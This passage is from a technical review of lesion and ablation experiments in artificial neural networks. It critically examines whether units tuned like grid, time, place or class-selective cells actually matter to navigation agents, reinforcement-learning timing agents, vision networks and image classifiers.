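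This agrees with Schøyen and colleagues that a high grid score does not mean a unit is especially important. But differences in importance are hard to detect in a network that performs almost as well with a fifth of a layer missing, because redundant units can compensate for one another. The comparison group is also a problem, because band-like units have low grid scores and any in these networks would have counted as heterogeneous. If a few such units were crucial, a random sample of heterogeneous units would include only some of them, and the average over 100 samples would not identify them.

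### One agent or two

In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) again lesioned networks of Sorscher's type, using more networks and removing more units. They trained five networks to track one agent and five to track two agents at once. They ranked each network's units by grid score, by border score and by a new band score, which measures how well a unit's map matches the best-fitting pattern of parallel waves. From each ranking they removed the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of units and compared the resulting error with the error after removing random units.

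In the one-agent networks, removing the 5% of units with the highest grid scores did not do significantly more damage than removing random units (p = 0.11), but removing 10% or more did. This partly contradicts Schøyen and colleagues. The results may differ because they removed at most 360 units, or 9% of the network, just below the 10% at which Redman and colleagues first found an effect. Silent units may also have contributed. If the networks contained many of them and the random removals included them, the comparison would overstate the importance of grid-like units.

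At every level, each comparison for border and band scores gave a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest possible when comparing five networks with 50 random removals. This means every targeted removal did more damage than every random one. A score for single units can therefore identify important units quite reliably if it measures the right pattern. Neuroscientists had a standard score for lattices, but Redman and colleagues knew of none for bands.

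The two-agent networks depended on different units. They had weaker lattices and no clear torus, and removing units with high grid scores never did more damage than removing random ones. Border and band scores predicted damage only at some levels of ablation. The units that mattered at every level were tuned to the position of one agent relative to the other, and many were most active when the two were close together. Redman and colleagues found these units by applying the information measure of Skaggs and colleagues to relative position instead of position on the floor. The researchers had expected that removing these units would hurt performance, because two nearby agents are hard to tell apart. In these networks, tuning to a variable that was important for the task therefore predicted a causal role.

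The two-agent networks could also track a single agent with an error below 10 centimetres without further training, so path integration may not require a torus in the activity of the whole network. The evidence is not conclusive, because if a network kept a separate torus for each agent, its joint activity would lie on a four-dimensional surface, and the analysis tested for the loops and cavity of a two-dimensional torus.

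### Path integration without grid-like units

Some networks path integrate without any grid-like units. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, 2025) trained a recurrent network in six environments of different shapes without prescribing its output units' tuning curves. A fixed formula assigns each output unit a centre, which is the average of the positions where it is active, weighted by its activity. It then estimates the current position by averaging all the output units' centres, again weighted by activity. Training rewards only accurate position estimates and low activity in the recurrent units.

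The output units came to resemble place cells, and the most active recurrent units resembled border cells. No grid-like units appeared, although the centres of the output units' fields clustered in a hexagonal arrangement. When the network moved to another environment, the recurrent units mainly changed how active they were and kept their preferred locations, whereas Schøyen's toroidal units had shifted together. Based on their model, Pettersen and colleagues question whether path integration requires grid cells.

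A difference between the tasks may explain the border tuning. Schøyen's network received its starting position, but the network of Pettersen and colleagues received only its velocity and a signal identifying the environment. It had to work out its position by moving around, and its error fell after some initial exploration. The walls are the main clue to its position because they limit where the agent can go, and border-tuned units are an obvious way to use that clue.

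## Time cells and ramping cells in reinforcement-learning agents

Band-like units made up a minority of Schøyen's path-integration network, so removing them could be compared with removing random units. This kind of comparison is much weaker in agents trained on tasks with long intervals, because the activity of almost all their recurrent units varies with elapsed time. Lin and colleagues lesioned and silenced these units to find out how they contribute to the agents' behaviour.

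### Neurons tuned to elapsed time

A time cell is a neuron that fires at a particular moment in an interval, for instance eight seconds after a light goes off. Different time cells prefer different moments, so they fire in sequence across the interval. A ramping cell's activity steadily rises or falls over the interval. In principle, another part of the brain could use either type as a clock, estimating the elapsed time based on which time cell is firing or how far a ramping cell's activity has risen or fallen.

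Some results from animals cast doubt on this. Lin and colleagues cite one study in which time cells fired in sequence while rats ran loops that required no memory. In another, rats compared the durations of two vibrations, and the time encoded by ramping cells in the striatum did not match the durations that the rats perceived.

### A timing task and a memory task

In the duration task, the agent has to compare two stimuli separated by 20 time steps. Each stimulus lasts 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40 steps, and the two durations always differ. In the memory task, the agent sees one of two stimuli, waits 40 steps, and then has to choose the stimulus it did not see. The choice appears automatically at the end of the wait, so the agent can choose correctly without keeping track of time.

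The agents have an actor-critic design, with the policy as the actor and the reward estimate as the critic. Both outputs receive input from the same 128 recurrent units through a layer of 128 linear units. Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents per task, each with starting weights set by a different random seed, for a total of 6,400 recurrent units per task.

The researchers counted a unit as a ramping cell if its tuning curve correlated with a straight line at 0.9 or more. They counted it as a time cell if its tuning curve carried more information about elapsed time, by the measure of Skaggs and colleagues, than 99% of shuffled curves. If a unit ramped, they subtracted the straight line and looked for a peak in what remained, so a unit could qualify as both.

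Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks. The number of time cells was similar, but there were more ramping cells in the duration task. This fits the idea that ramps help with timing, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. The number of ramping cells in the memory task fell when the researchers stopped resetting the recurrent units to zero between trials.

### Why untrained networks are full of time cells

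Almost every unit in an untrained network also qualified as a time cell, although none qualified as a ramping cell. So many units qualified as time cells largely because of how Lin and colleagues calculated the chance level. They shifted each episode's activity by a different random number of steps, then averaged over the episodes. Averaging thousands of these shifted copies produces a nearly flat curve, which scores close to 0 bits. A unit whose activity fades after a stimulus ends, with values of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ in four successive bins, scores 0.36 bits and easily qualifies. Qualifying therefore means only that a unit's activity changes in a repeatable way after the interval begins, as it will in almost any recurrent network that has just lost its input.

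The other safeguards do little to exclude such units. The researchers required the curves from odd and even trials to match, but a network without noise repeats its activity almost exactly. They also rescaled each unit's activity to its own minimum and maximum, so a tiny drift counted as much as a large change. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that sorting units by the time of their peak, the usual way to display time cells, is bound to produce a sequence.

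The criterion for ramping cells is harder to meet by accident. Activity that decays exponentially, losing 63% of its size every 10 steps, has an absolute correlation of 0.898 with a straight line over a 40-step delay, just below the threshold. Faster decay gives a weaker correlation. Ramping cells therefore indicate activity that changes over most of the delay, which these networks developed only through training.

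### Ramps and the value estimate

The memory task does not require timing, but learning it requires the agent to estimate future reward. These agents discount the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that is n steps away has the value:

V = 0.99ⁿ

The value rises almost linearly from 0.67 at the start of a 40-step delay to 1 at the end. An accurate value estimate is therefore a ramp, and recurrent units that ramp would be a convenient way to produce it.

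Lin and colleagues tested whether value estimation leads to ramping cells by training agents with separate value and policy pathways, each with 128 recurrent units. Many of these agents failed to learn the memory task, but in those that succeeded, the value pathway had many time cells and ramping cells. The policy pathway had almost no ramping cells, and its units oscillated during the delay.

The pathways also differed in how their activity depended on the stimulus. In the value pathway, nearly every unit had the same tuning curve for both stimuli, with correlations close to 1. This makes sense because the expected reward is the same for both. In the policy pathway, most units' curves for the two stimuli were negatively correlated, so their activity encoded which stimulus the agent had to remember.

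After training, the value pathway has no connection to the agent's actions, so lesioning all 128 of its recurrent units would not change any choice, however well they are tuned to time. These units are like h1, the corridor agent's well-tuned but unused unit, except that they were trained. In the ordinary agents, the same recurrent units feed both outputs, so a unit's tuning curve does not show how much it contributes to the policy and how much to the value estimate.

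In another version of the memory task, without separate pathways, the agents always had to choose "left", whatever they had seen before the delay. Time and ramping cells still appeared, but the agents performed well even after lesions. Time-tuned units can therefore be common in an agent whose choices depend little on its recurrent activity.

### Lesions did more harm than silencing

Lin and colleagues lesioned between 5 and 125 units, in steps of 5, chosen from the time cells, the ramping cells or the whole network. They made 50 random selections of each type in each agent and tested the agent for 100 trials. Performance fell as they lesioned more units and eventually approached chance. The decline was about the same for all three types of lesion in both tasks, and Lin and colleagues describe the drops as equivalent.

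When the researchers silenced units instead of lesioning them, the three types again had similar effects, but it took many more silenced units to do harm. Silencing removes only a unit's direct contribution to the readout, so most of the damage from a lesion must come from its effect on the rest of the recurrent network. Lin and colleagues conclude that time and ramping cells contribute largely by sustaining the network's dynamics.

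The two tests are likely to give very different results in these tasks. In the duration task, the agent responds only after both stimuli have ended. Silencing a unit halfway through the first stimulus cannot affect that response, because it leaves the activity of the recurrent network unchanged. For this test, only the unit's activity at the time of the response matters. A lesion at the same point in the first stimulus can change every later step, including what the agent remembers about the first duration.

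This also limits what we can conclude about timing from the difference. A recurrent network can keep time only by passing activity from one step to the next, so a clock made of time cells would be part of the recurrent dynamics. Lesioning the clock would ruin the agent's judgements, but silencing a few of its units at the moment of response might have no effect. Units that sustain activity for some other purpose would give the same results. The experiment is good evidence that the units matter mainly through their effects on other units, but it does not show whether those effects include measuring time.

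### When nearly every unit is tuned

Disrupting time cells, ramping cells or random units did equal damage, which suggests that tuning to time does not predict a unit's importance. However, the random sets came from the whole network and so included tuned units. Lin and colleagues give the numbers of time cells, ramping cells and units of neither type only as bars in a chart. The closest figure they state is the number of units with significant information about the combination of stimulus and elapsed time, which was 5,889 of 6,400 (92%) in the duration task and 5,888 in the memory task.

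On average, then, a random set of five units contains 4.6 informative ones, and about two thirds of such sets contain nothing else. A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the comparison. Let f be the share of tuned units, a the average damage from removing one tuned unit, and b the average damage from removing one untuned unit. If damage adds up across units, removing n tuned units does damage na, and removing n random units does damage n(fa + (1 − f)b). The difference is:

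n(1 − f)(a − b)

With f = 0.92, the difference is only 8% of what it would be if the comparison set contained only untuned units. Even if untuned units contributed nothing, random lesions would do 92% as much damage as targeted ones. The two curves would be hard to tell apart by eye, and Lin and colleagues report no statistical test of how different they could be.

The 92% is only a rough guide to f, because a unit can carry significant joint information without meeting the criteria for a time or ramping cell. If only 50% of the units met those criteria, the comparison would retain half of the true difference. The published figures are not enough to determine where the agents fall between 50% and 92%.

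Large lesions make the groups even more similar, because any two sets of 100 units from a network of 128 share at least 72. When the researchers ran out of time cells or ramping cells, they filled the set with units of other types. Many units in the duration task also qualified as both time cells and ramping cells, which blurs the comparison between the two. Schøyen and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their random sets contained silent units and lesioning those sets did too little damage. In both cases, the result depends on what the random set contains.

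A better control would remove only untuned units and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of tuned units. By the joint-information measure, the duration agents have only about 10 untuned units each (511 in total), so the sets would have to be small. The two sets should also have similar average activity and outgoing weights, because setting a unit to zero does little if its activity or outgoing weights are already near zero. Measuring the change in the probability of the correct action could reveal effects too small to change the choice.

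Alternatively, an experimenter could lesion all 6,400 units one at a time and test whether the damage increases with the strength of a unit's tuning, which would avoid dividing the units into tuned and untuned. But neither experiment would show that the units measure time, since strongly tuned units might matter for other reasons.

Shifting the ramping cells towards their later activity would test that more directly. If the agent reads the duration from these cells, giving them their step-25 activity at step 15 of the first stimulus should make it overestimate that stimulus's duration by up to 10 steps. The control would be to shift an equal number of other units in the same way. Shifting the whole network would not show whether the agent relies on the ramping cells, because the network would then be in exactly the state it normally reaches 10 steps later.

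### Elapsed time on correct and incorrect trials

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agents' mistakes came from poor encoding of time. They fitted a linear model to estimate elapsed time from recurrent activity on correct trials, then applied it to correct and incorrect trials. It was equally accurate on both. They conclude that encoding time is separate from judging durations, as in the rats that compared vibrations.

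Huang, Lin and Richards (2022), in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, had reached the same conclusion with four agents of 512 recurrent units. Their model recovered the elapsed time during a stimulus with 99.56% accuracy. It also worked during the delay between the stimuli, when the agent did not need to time anything. In both studies, most units kept the same preferred moment regardless of the stimulus's duration, so they tracked time in steps rather than as a fraction of the interval.

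However, the network's design nearly guarantees equal accuracy on correct and incorrect trials. Lin's agents start every trial with their recurrent units at zero, and the only randomness described after training is in sampling actions from the policy. Activity at a given step of the first stimulus should therefore be identical in every trial. Seven durations make only 42 ordered pairs, so 5,000 episodes would repeat each pair about 119 times. Correct and incorrect trials with the same pair would have the same activity until the response and differ only in the action the agent drew.

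The two groups of trials can still differ in which pairs of durations they contain, because agents make more mistakes when the durations are close. But for any given pair, the activity cannot encode time worse on incorrect trials than on correct ones. In a rat, neural activity varies from trial to trial, so a poor record of time could cause a particular mistake. The agents' result resembles the finding in rats but does not test this possibility.

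To choose correctly, the agent must track elapsed time, remember the first duration, and compare it with the second. An agent with a poor memory would make mistakes even when its current activity encoded elapsed time correctly. Accurate timing on incorrect trials therefore would not show that the agent ignores elapsed time, even in a noisy network.

### Time, place and stimulus together

Lin and colleagues also gave the memory task to agents that could move around a triangular arena during the delay. The 256 recurrent units again included time and ramping cells. Together, the units carried information about time, place and stimulus. Randomising place significantly reduced this information, but randomising time (p = 0.12) or stimulus (p = 0.14) did not. Lin and colleagues suggest that units that appear tuned to time may represent other variables that change with time, such as the agent's position.

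The result for the stimulus calls for caution because the agent had to remember the stimulus to succeed. It may have stored the memory partly in its own position, by moving towards the side it was about to choose. Position would then already provide most of the information that the stimulus could add, and randomising the stimulus alone would remove little. The same could be true of time if the agent followed a regular route. If randomising one variable removes little information, that variable adds little to the others, but the agent may still need it.

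### One mechanism for both cell types

A later study gives a mathematical reason why time cells and ramping cells can occur together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained an agent to pick the longest of three stimuli. It has a recurrent layer whose units do not affect one another during a delay. Each unit's state is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a plane. At every step, the network multiplies the state by a fixed number λ:

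h(t + 1) = λ h(t)

When λ has magnitude 1, the state moves around a circle at constant speed. The unit's recorded activity is the state's horizontal position, which rises and falls as a cosine.

The point's speed and starting position determine whether the unit looks like a ramping cell or a time cell. Over a 30-step delay, a point that starts at the far right and takes 60 steps to go round completes half a turn. The unit's activity falls from 1 to −1 and has a correlation of about −0.99 with a straight line, so it looks like a ramping cell. A point that starts at the far left and takes 30 steps to go round completes a full turn. The unit's activity then peaks in the middle of the delay, so it looks like a time cell. The two units work in the same way and could serve the same purpose.

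Using criteria similar to Lin's, Lu and colleagues classified about 20% of the units as time cells and about 60% as ramping cells. At least a fifth of the units were neither, so this network would be better suited to a comparison with untuned units. Lu and colleagues removed no units, but they compared networks with different starting weights. Networks whose starting weights came from a mathematical scheme for storing the recent past efficiently produced orderly sequences even before training, while those with random starting weights did not produce them even after training.

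The orderly network got 86.5% correct and the random one 85.4%, so orderly sequences were not necessary for this task. When the researchers lengthened the delay from 30 to 100 steps, accuracy fell to about 74% in both networks. Retraining only the readout raised accuracy to 88.0% in the orderly network but only to 78.5% in the random one.

Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that time cells belong to a reusable basis for timing. But the starting weights also determine how well a network retains information over long delays. The orderly network may have adapted better because of its longer memory, and the sequences may simply reflect that memory. To test this, researchers would need networks that retain information equally well but differ in whether their units peak in sequence.

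### Oscillating units and the readout

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to produce an interval instead of judging one. The agent watched a video one frame at a time and earned a reward for marking every fourth frame. Most of its 256 recurrent units oscillated once every four steps. The units with the largest readout weights for the marking action oscillated especially strongly and peaked when the agent had to mark a frame.

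The agent kept time by itself, because it earned the full reward of 5 per episode even on a blank video. The readout weights show that the oscillating units have strong direct connections to the action output, which tuning curves cannot show. But the correct action repeats every four steps, so any unit that helps produce it, or merely receives information about it, could oscillate at that rate. Pednekar and colleagues did not remove any units. Silencing the units with large weights would show whether the agent needs their direct contribution to act on time, and lesioning them would show whether they also sustain the rhythm.

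The tuning that researchers find also depends on the task they choose. Lin's value pathways developed ramps, whereas his policy pathways and Pednekar's agent developed oscillations. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) note that such findings vary considerably with the task and its rewards, and they offer a common set of simulated cooking tasks for comparing agents. In one task, the agent puts an onion in an oven and can collect the soup only after a hidden timer runs out. An agent can succeed without timing anything if it tries the oven at every step, so Pednekar and colleagues record when it first checks. An agent that waits until the soup is nearly ready must have learned something about the interval, which makes it a better subject for lesions than one that checks continuously.

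## Place-like units in vision networks that never learned to navigate

Untrained recurrent networks contain many time cells because their activity changes in a repeatable way after an input ends. Tuning to place can appear just as easily in networks that process images. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, showed views of a simulated room to networks built to recognise objects. Many units met common criteria for place cells, border cells (active along a wall) or head-direction cells (active when the animal faces a particular direction). Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random weights.

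### Object-recognition networks in a simulated laboratory

The room was a detailed three-dimensional model of a laboratory, 6.29 wide and 10.81 deep in the software's units. A simulated animal could stand at 289 points in a 17 by 17 grid, which covered a square only 2 units wide. It took 24 pictures at each point, turning 15 degrees between them, for a total of 6,936 images.

Luo and colleagues gave these images to three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. The researchers tested each network both with weights trained to recognise objects in photographs and with random starting weights. They did not train the networks any further on the room. The networks processed each image separately, had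 no memory and received no information about the animal's movements.

Luo and colleagues tested how well the units' activity could predict the animal's coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They used a linear decoder, which estimates each quantity from a weighted sum of the activities in one layer. They fitted the decoder to images from some of the locations and tested it on the others. In all three networks, trained or untrained, it did much better than guessing at random or always answering with the centre of the range, even when fitted to only 30% of the locations, or about 87. The errors are shown only as curves on a graph, but for scale, always guessing the centre of this floor would miss by about 40% of its width on average. Deeper layers usually gave smaller errors, and the trained VGG-16 did better than the untrained one.

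Both baselines ignore the image, so beating them shows that the activity carries information about position, but not that the network made this information easier to decode. Comparison with a linear decoder applied directly to the pixels would show how much the network adds.

### The criteria for place, head-direction and border units

Under the place criterion, each field (a patch of floor where the unit is active) had to cover at least 10 pixels of the unit's activity map and at most half of the environment. For head direction, Luo and colleagues drew an arrow pointing along each of the 24 headings. Each arrow's length was the unit's average activity at that heading, and they then averaged the arrows. The arrows average to zero if the unit is equally active at every heading, but if its activity is concentrated around one heading, the average arrow is long and points that way.

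The border score, which Luo and colleagues took from Banino and colleagues, compares a unit's mean activity near one wall, b, with its mean activity c in the middle of the floor:

border score = (b − c) / (b + c)

The unit's score is the highest of the four walls' values. A unit counts as border-like if it scores above 0.5, which requires it to be more than three times as active near one wall as in the middle. A unit whose activity rises steadily from 0 at one wall to its maximum at the opposite wall scores only about 0.3. If the activity instead stays at 0 for the first half of the floor and then rises steadily, the score is about 0.7. Many artificial units set negative values to zero, which turns a steady rise into the second kind of map if the rise starts far enough below zero.

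Luo and colleagues show the shares of units that met each criterion only in pie charts, but they report that many units in VGG-16 met the criteria at every depth and that most units were tuned to more than one variable. Tuning to both place and head direction was especially common. Like a unit that responds to a particular view, a unit with this tuning is active when the animal looks in one direction from one part of the floor. Uneven sampling cannot explain the combination, because the images cover every heading equally at every location.

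### Why images produce tuning to place

When an animal takes a small step without turning, the image in front of it changes only a little. In this room, neighbouring locations were 0.125 units apart, a small fraction of the room's width. A unit in a vision network computes a fixed function f of the image, and small changes in the image usually produce small changes in f. If I(x) is the image at position x, then

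|f(I(x)) − f(I(x′))| ≤ K · ‖I(x) − I(x′)‖

Here the double bars measure how different the two images are, and K limits how steeply the unit's activity can change with the image. Unless K is very large, the unit has similar activity at neighbouring positions, so its map of the floor consists of broad regions of high and low activity. Setting negative values to zero leaves one or more separate patches that look like place fields, whether or not the network has been trained.

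A corridor with five positions shows how different cell types can come from the same few inputs. A door stands one step beyond each end, and its apparent size is 1 divided by its distance from the viewer. Two units combine the apparent sizes of the left door (L) and the right door (R) with different weights and set negative results to 0.

| Position | L | R | Unit A: 1 − L − R | Unit B: L − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
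| 0 (left end) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A looks like a place cell for the middle of the corridor, and unit B looks like a border cell for the left end. Nobody chose these weights to represent position, and a network with random weights will contain many similar combinations.

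Head-direction tuning arises because the image changes more when the animal turns than when it moves to a new location. The animal stayed within a small area, so the far side of the laboratory looked much the same from every location. A unit that responds to something on that side will be active at the same headings almost everywhere on the floor.

Smoothness also helps explain why the decoder worked at locations it had not been fitted to. The animal's x coordinate is a smooth function of position, and a weighted sum of many different smooth maps can approximate it even if none of the maps resembles it.

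The usual shift test would not remove such units, because position partly determines what the animal sees and therefore how active the units are. Unit A would easily pass the test in a long recording, and should, because its tuning is real.

### Leaving tuned units out of the decoder

Luo and colleagues then asked whether the decoder needed the most strongly tuned units. They ranked the units by the peak activity of their place fields, number of fields, head-direction tuning and border tuning. For each ranking, they excluded a growing share of units from the top and fitted a new decoder to the rest. The decoding error for the matching variable hardly changed, even after they excluded a large proportion of the highest-ranked units, and excluding the same number at random gave similar results.

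Excluding the units with the largest decoder weights impaired decoding more, and the impairment grew with the number excluded. But a new decoder could still estimate the variables after the researchers excluded a high proportion of these units, so the information was spread widely across each layer. Thousands of units responded to views of one small room, so many of their maps were probably close to weighted sums of other units' maps.

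In a shorter conference version of the work, Luo and colleagues call these exclusions "lesions". The exclusions differ from the lesions of agents in earlier sections because no behaviour depended on the units and Luo and colleagues fitted a new decoder after each exclusion. The test therefore shows where information about position is available, but not which units an agent relies on, because an agent's readout is not refitted when its units are lesioned.

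Lesioning and exclusion analysis can give very different results, as in the three-unit corridor agent, whose readout computes h2 − h3. Lesioning h2 reduces the agent to chance. But a newly fitted decoder would be right every time without h2 or without h3, by reading the goal from h1, and also without h1, by computing h2 − h3. An exclusion analysis would therefore suggest that no single unit matters.

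The comparison with random exclusions is also weaker than it looks. Most units in these networks were tuned to something spatial, so a random set consisted largely of tuned units, as in Lin's timing agents. According to the full paper, the researchers chose units for this control without regard to their spatial score, but according to the conference version, they chose at random among the spatial units. If the conference version is correct, the control would compare strongly tuned units only with more weakly tuned ones.

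### Objections from the reviewers

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* appeared in eLife in August 2024 as a preprint with three public reviews. The journal rated the findings important but the evidence for the main conclusion incomplete. One reviewer writes that the room may have made the result easy to obtain, because its walls have strong, distinctive edges that simple visual filters could use to identify a location. The reviewer also points out that place and head-direction cells in rodents persist in the dark, where a network driven only by images would have nothing to respond to.

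The third reviewer doubts that the units resemble real cells closely enough. Few units were tuned to place but not to head direction, whereas many hippocampal cells are not strongly selective for heading. The responses of the head-direction units shown in the paper also vary a good deal with location, while those of most real head-direction cells barely do. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of all the real head-direction cells rotate together, including those that face away from it. In a network that processes each image separately, moving a landmark should affect only units that respond to images containing it. As with the lattices of a grid module, the relations between cells distinguish the two explanations better than a single cell's tuning curve does.

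This reviewer also objects that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. To claim that tuned units have no privileged role, Luo and colleagues would need to lesion the tuned units in a network that navigates and test how well it still found its way. The reviewer adds that the case for place cells in animals rests partly on experiments that manipulated the cells, which the paper does not discuss.

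Luo and colleagues reply that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They say researchers should rule out this simple explanation before giving a newly found cell type a special role. That is a reasonable defence of the first half of their title, since the networks show that units can meet these criteria without any training in navigation. It does not defend the second half, because "superfluousness" is a claim about what the cells contribute to spatial cognition, which the exclusions did not test. They go further and recommend that the search for cell types "should now be relegated to history".

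Another reviewer argued that fitting a decoder to spatial targets had in effect turned the vision networks into navigation networks. Luo and colleagues answer that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that decoding also worked with untrained networks. The second point is weak because the decoder learned from spatial targets in both cases. A better answer is that fitting the decoder did not change the networks' weights, so it cannot have created the tuning.

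The same reviewer asked about grid cells, which do not appear in the analysis. The researchers' provisional reply does not address this, but it proposes new experiments with different rooms and with images blurred to approximate a rodent's eyesight. The eLife version is still marked as not revised, so it does not include results from those experiments.

### Number, faces and the untrained-network control

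Untrained vision networks also contain units tuned to variables other than place. Kim and colleagues (2021) reported units in an untrained network that responded most to images with a particular number of dots. They traced this tuning to combinations of units whose activity rose with the number of dots and units whose activity fell. Unit A in the corridor gets its peak in the same way, from one door that looks larger as the animal walks and another that looks smaller. Baek and colleagues (2021) found units in untrained networks that responded more to faces than to other objects, as well as units that preferred various other kinds of object.

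Both groups presented their results as evidence that a brain could have such selectivity before any visual experience. The results also imply that a number-tuned or face-tuned unit in a trained network need not come from its training.

A researcher can check this by running the same analysis, with the same inputs and criteria, on networks that have the same architecture but random weights. Several such networks are needed because the number of tuned units may vary with the weights. If 40% of the trained units and 38% of the untrained ones meet a criterion, training has hardly changed the share, so it is no evidence of what the network learned. In Lin's agents, training increased the share of ramping cells but not of time cells. A higher share in the trained network still doesn't show which part of training caused the increase. Grid-like units, for instance, depended on the choice of training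 target as well as on the task.

For an agent that sees through a camera, comparing the trained network with an untrained one matters most for place tuning, because the camera's images change smoothly as the agent moves. The experimenter has to replay the same images to both networks, since an untrained agent choosing its own actions would visit different places and see different things.

The control compares tuning before and after training, but it does not test whether the trained network uses a tuned unit. Training can make use of tuning that was already present. Luo's decoder estimated position from units with random weights, and an agent's readout could learn to do the same. Lesioning those units would then impair the agent's navigation, even though training had not changed their tuning.

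## Class-selective units in image classifiers

Luo and colleagues showed that tuning to place can appear in vision networks, but those networks had no navigation task on which to test whether the tuned units were necessary. An image classifier is trained to name the class of a picture, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", and many of its units respond more to some classes than to others. The largest controlled tests of whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance have been done on classifiers. An experimenter can remove hundreds of units one by one, test the network after each removal on tens of thousands of labeled pictures, and train new networks whose units are more or less selective than usual.

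Most of these classifiers are convolutional, and a unit in them is a feature map, the output of one small filter at every position in the image. Researchers remove a unit by setting its whole map to zero. This counts as a lesion because the removal also affects the later layers.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured units with an index adapted from neuroscience:

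class selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's mean response to its preferred class, the one with the highest mean, and b is its mean response to the other classes. If a unit's mean responses are 6 to dogs, 3 to cats, 2 to ships and 1 to trucks, a is 6, b is 2 and the index is 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. The border score has the same form.

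Like the information index, it does not depend on the size of the responses, so a unit with a high score may have little influence on the next layer.

The index also gives higher scores to units that pick out one class than to units that separate large groups. With 1,000 equally common classes, half of them animals, a unit that responds at one fixed level to every animal and to nothing else conveys 1 bit about the class but scores only 0.33. A unit that responds only to beagles scores 1 but conveys about 0.01 bits, because it responds to only one picture in 1,000. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, and they repeated their tests using mutual information instead.

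### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They removed one unit at a time and measured how much the loss on test pictures rose. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class.

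In the digits network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The tests with mutual information gave similar results.

Depth probably explains part of the negative correlation. Units in later layers were more selective, and removing units in early layers did more damage, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found no relationship in the later layers, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones.

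Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. Part of their evidence came from batch normalisation, a standard procedure that rescales each unit's activity during training. It made networks rely less on individual units and made the units less class-selective, while increasing the information that each unit carried about the class. The researchers also warned that methods that interpret a network through its most selective units might mislead. However, they tested selectivity only for whole classes, and said that their results may not extend to units selective for features such as a shape or a texture.

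The choice of replacement value was less of a problem here than it might have been. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero after finding that holding a unit at its mean activity damaged performance more. This is plausible for units that cannot go negative and are often inactive, because the next layer often receives zeros from them, whereas a constant mean adds activity for images that would normally produce none.

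### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals but counted the errors in each class separately. One of their networks, AlexNet, had learned to recognise 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

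Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points.

When a unit is removed, the worst-hit of 365 classes will show a noticeable loss of accuracy even if the unit has no special relation to any class. If removing a unit switched 5% of the network's answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, the worst-hit class would typically lose nearly 5 percentage points by chance, given 200 test pictures per class. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be chance, and the worst-hit classes matched what the units responded to. Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance.

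Deleting more selective units tended to do more damage to the network's classification of the class they affected most. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, report a correlation of about 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. They call it relatively weak, since many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, based on the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two more. The model was correct 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing if all classes were equally likely. Tuning therefore helps predict which class will be harmed most, but the model was still wrong for most units. Like the network that Wang and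 Kording trained on pairs of transistors, it also needed the results of many removals before it could make predictions.

Each class also depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues searched for the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, adding one unit at a time to the set removed. Removing five of them lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Because the search selected units by their effect on accuracy, it shows that a few units matter a great deal to each class, but not that their tuning would have identified them.

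### How both results can hold

In a hypothetical classifier with 100 equally common classes, removing one selective unit lowers accuracy on its preferred class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the other classes, so overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Removing a broadly tuned unit lowers accuracy on every class by 2 points, so overall accuracy also falls by 2 points. The broadly tuned unit is four times as important if importance is measured by the drop in overall accuracy, but the selective unit is 25 times as important if it is measured by the drop in the worst-hit class.

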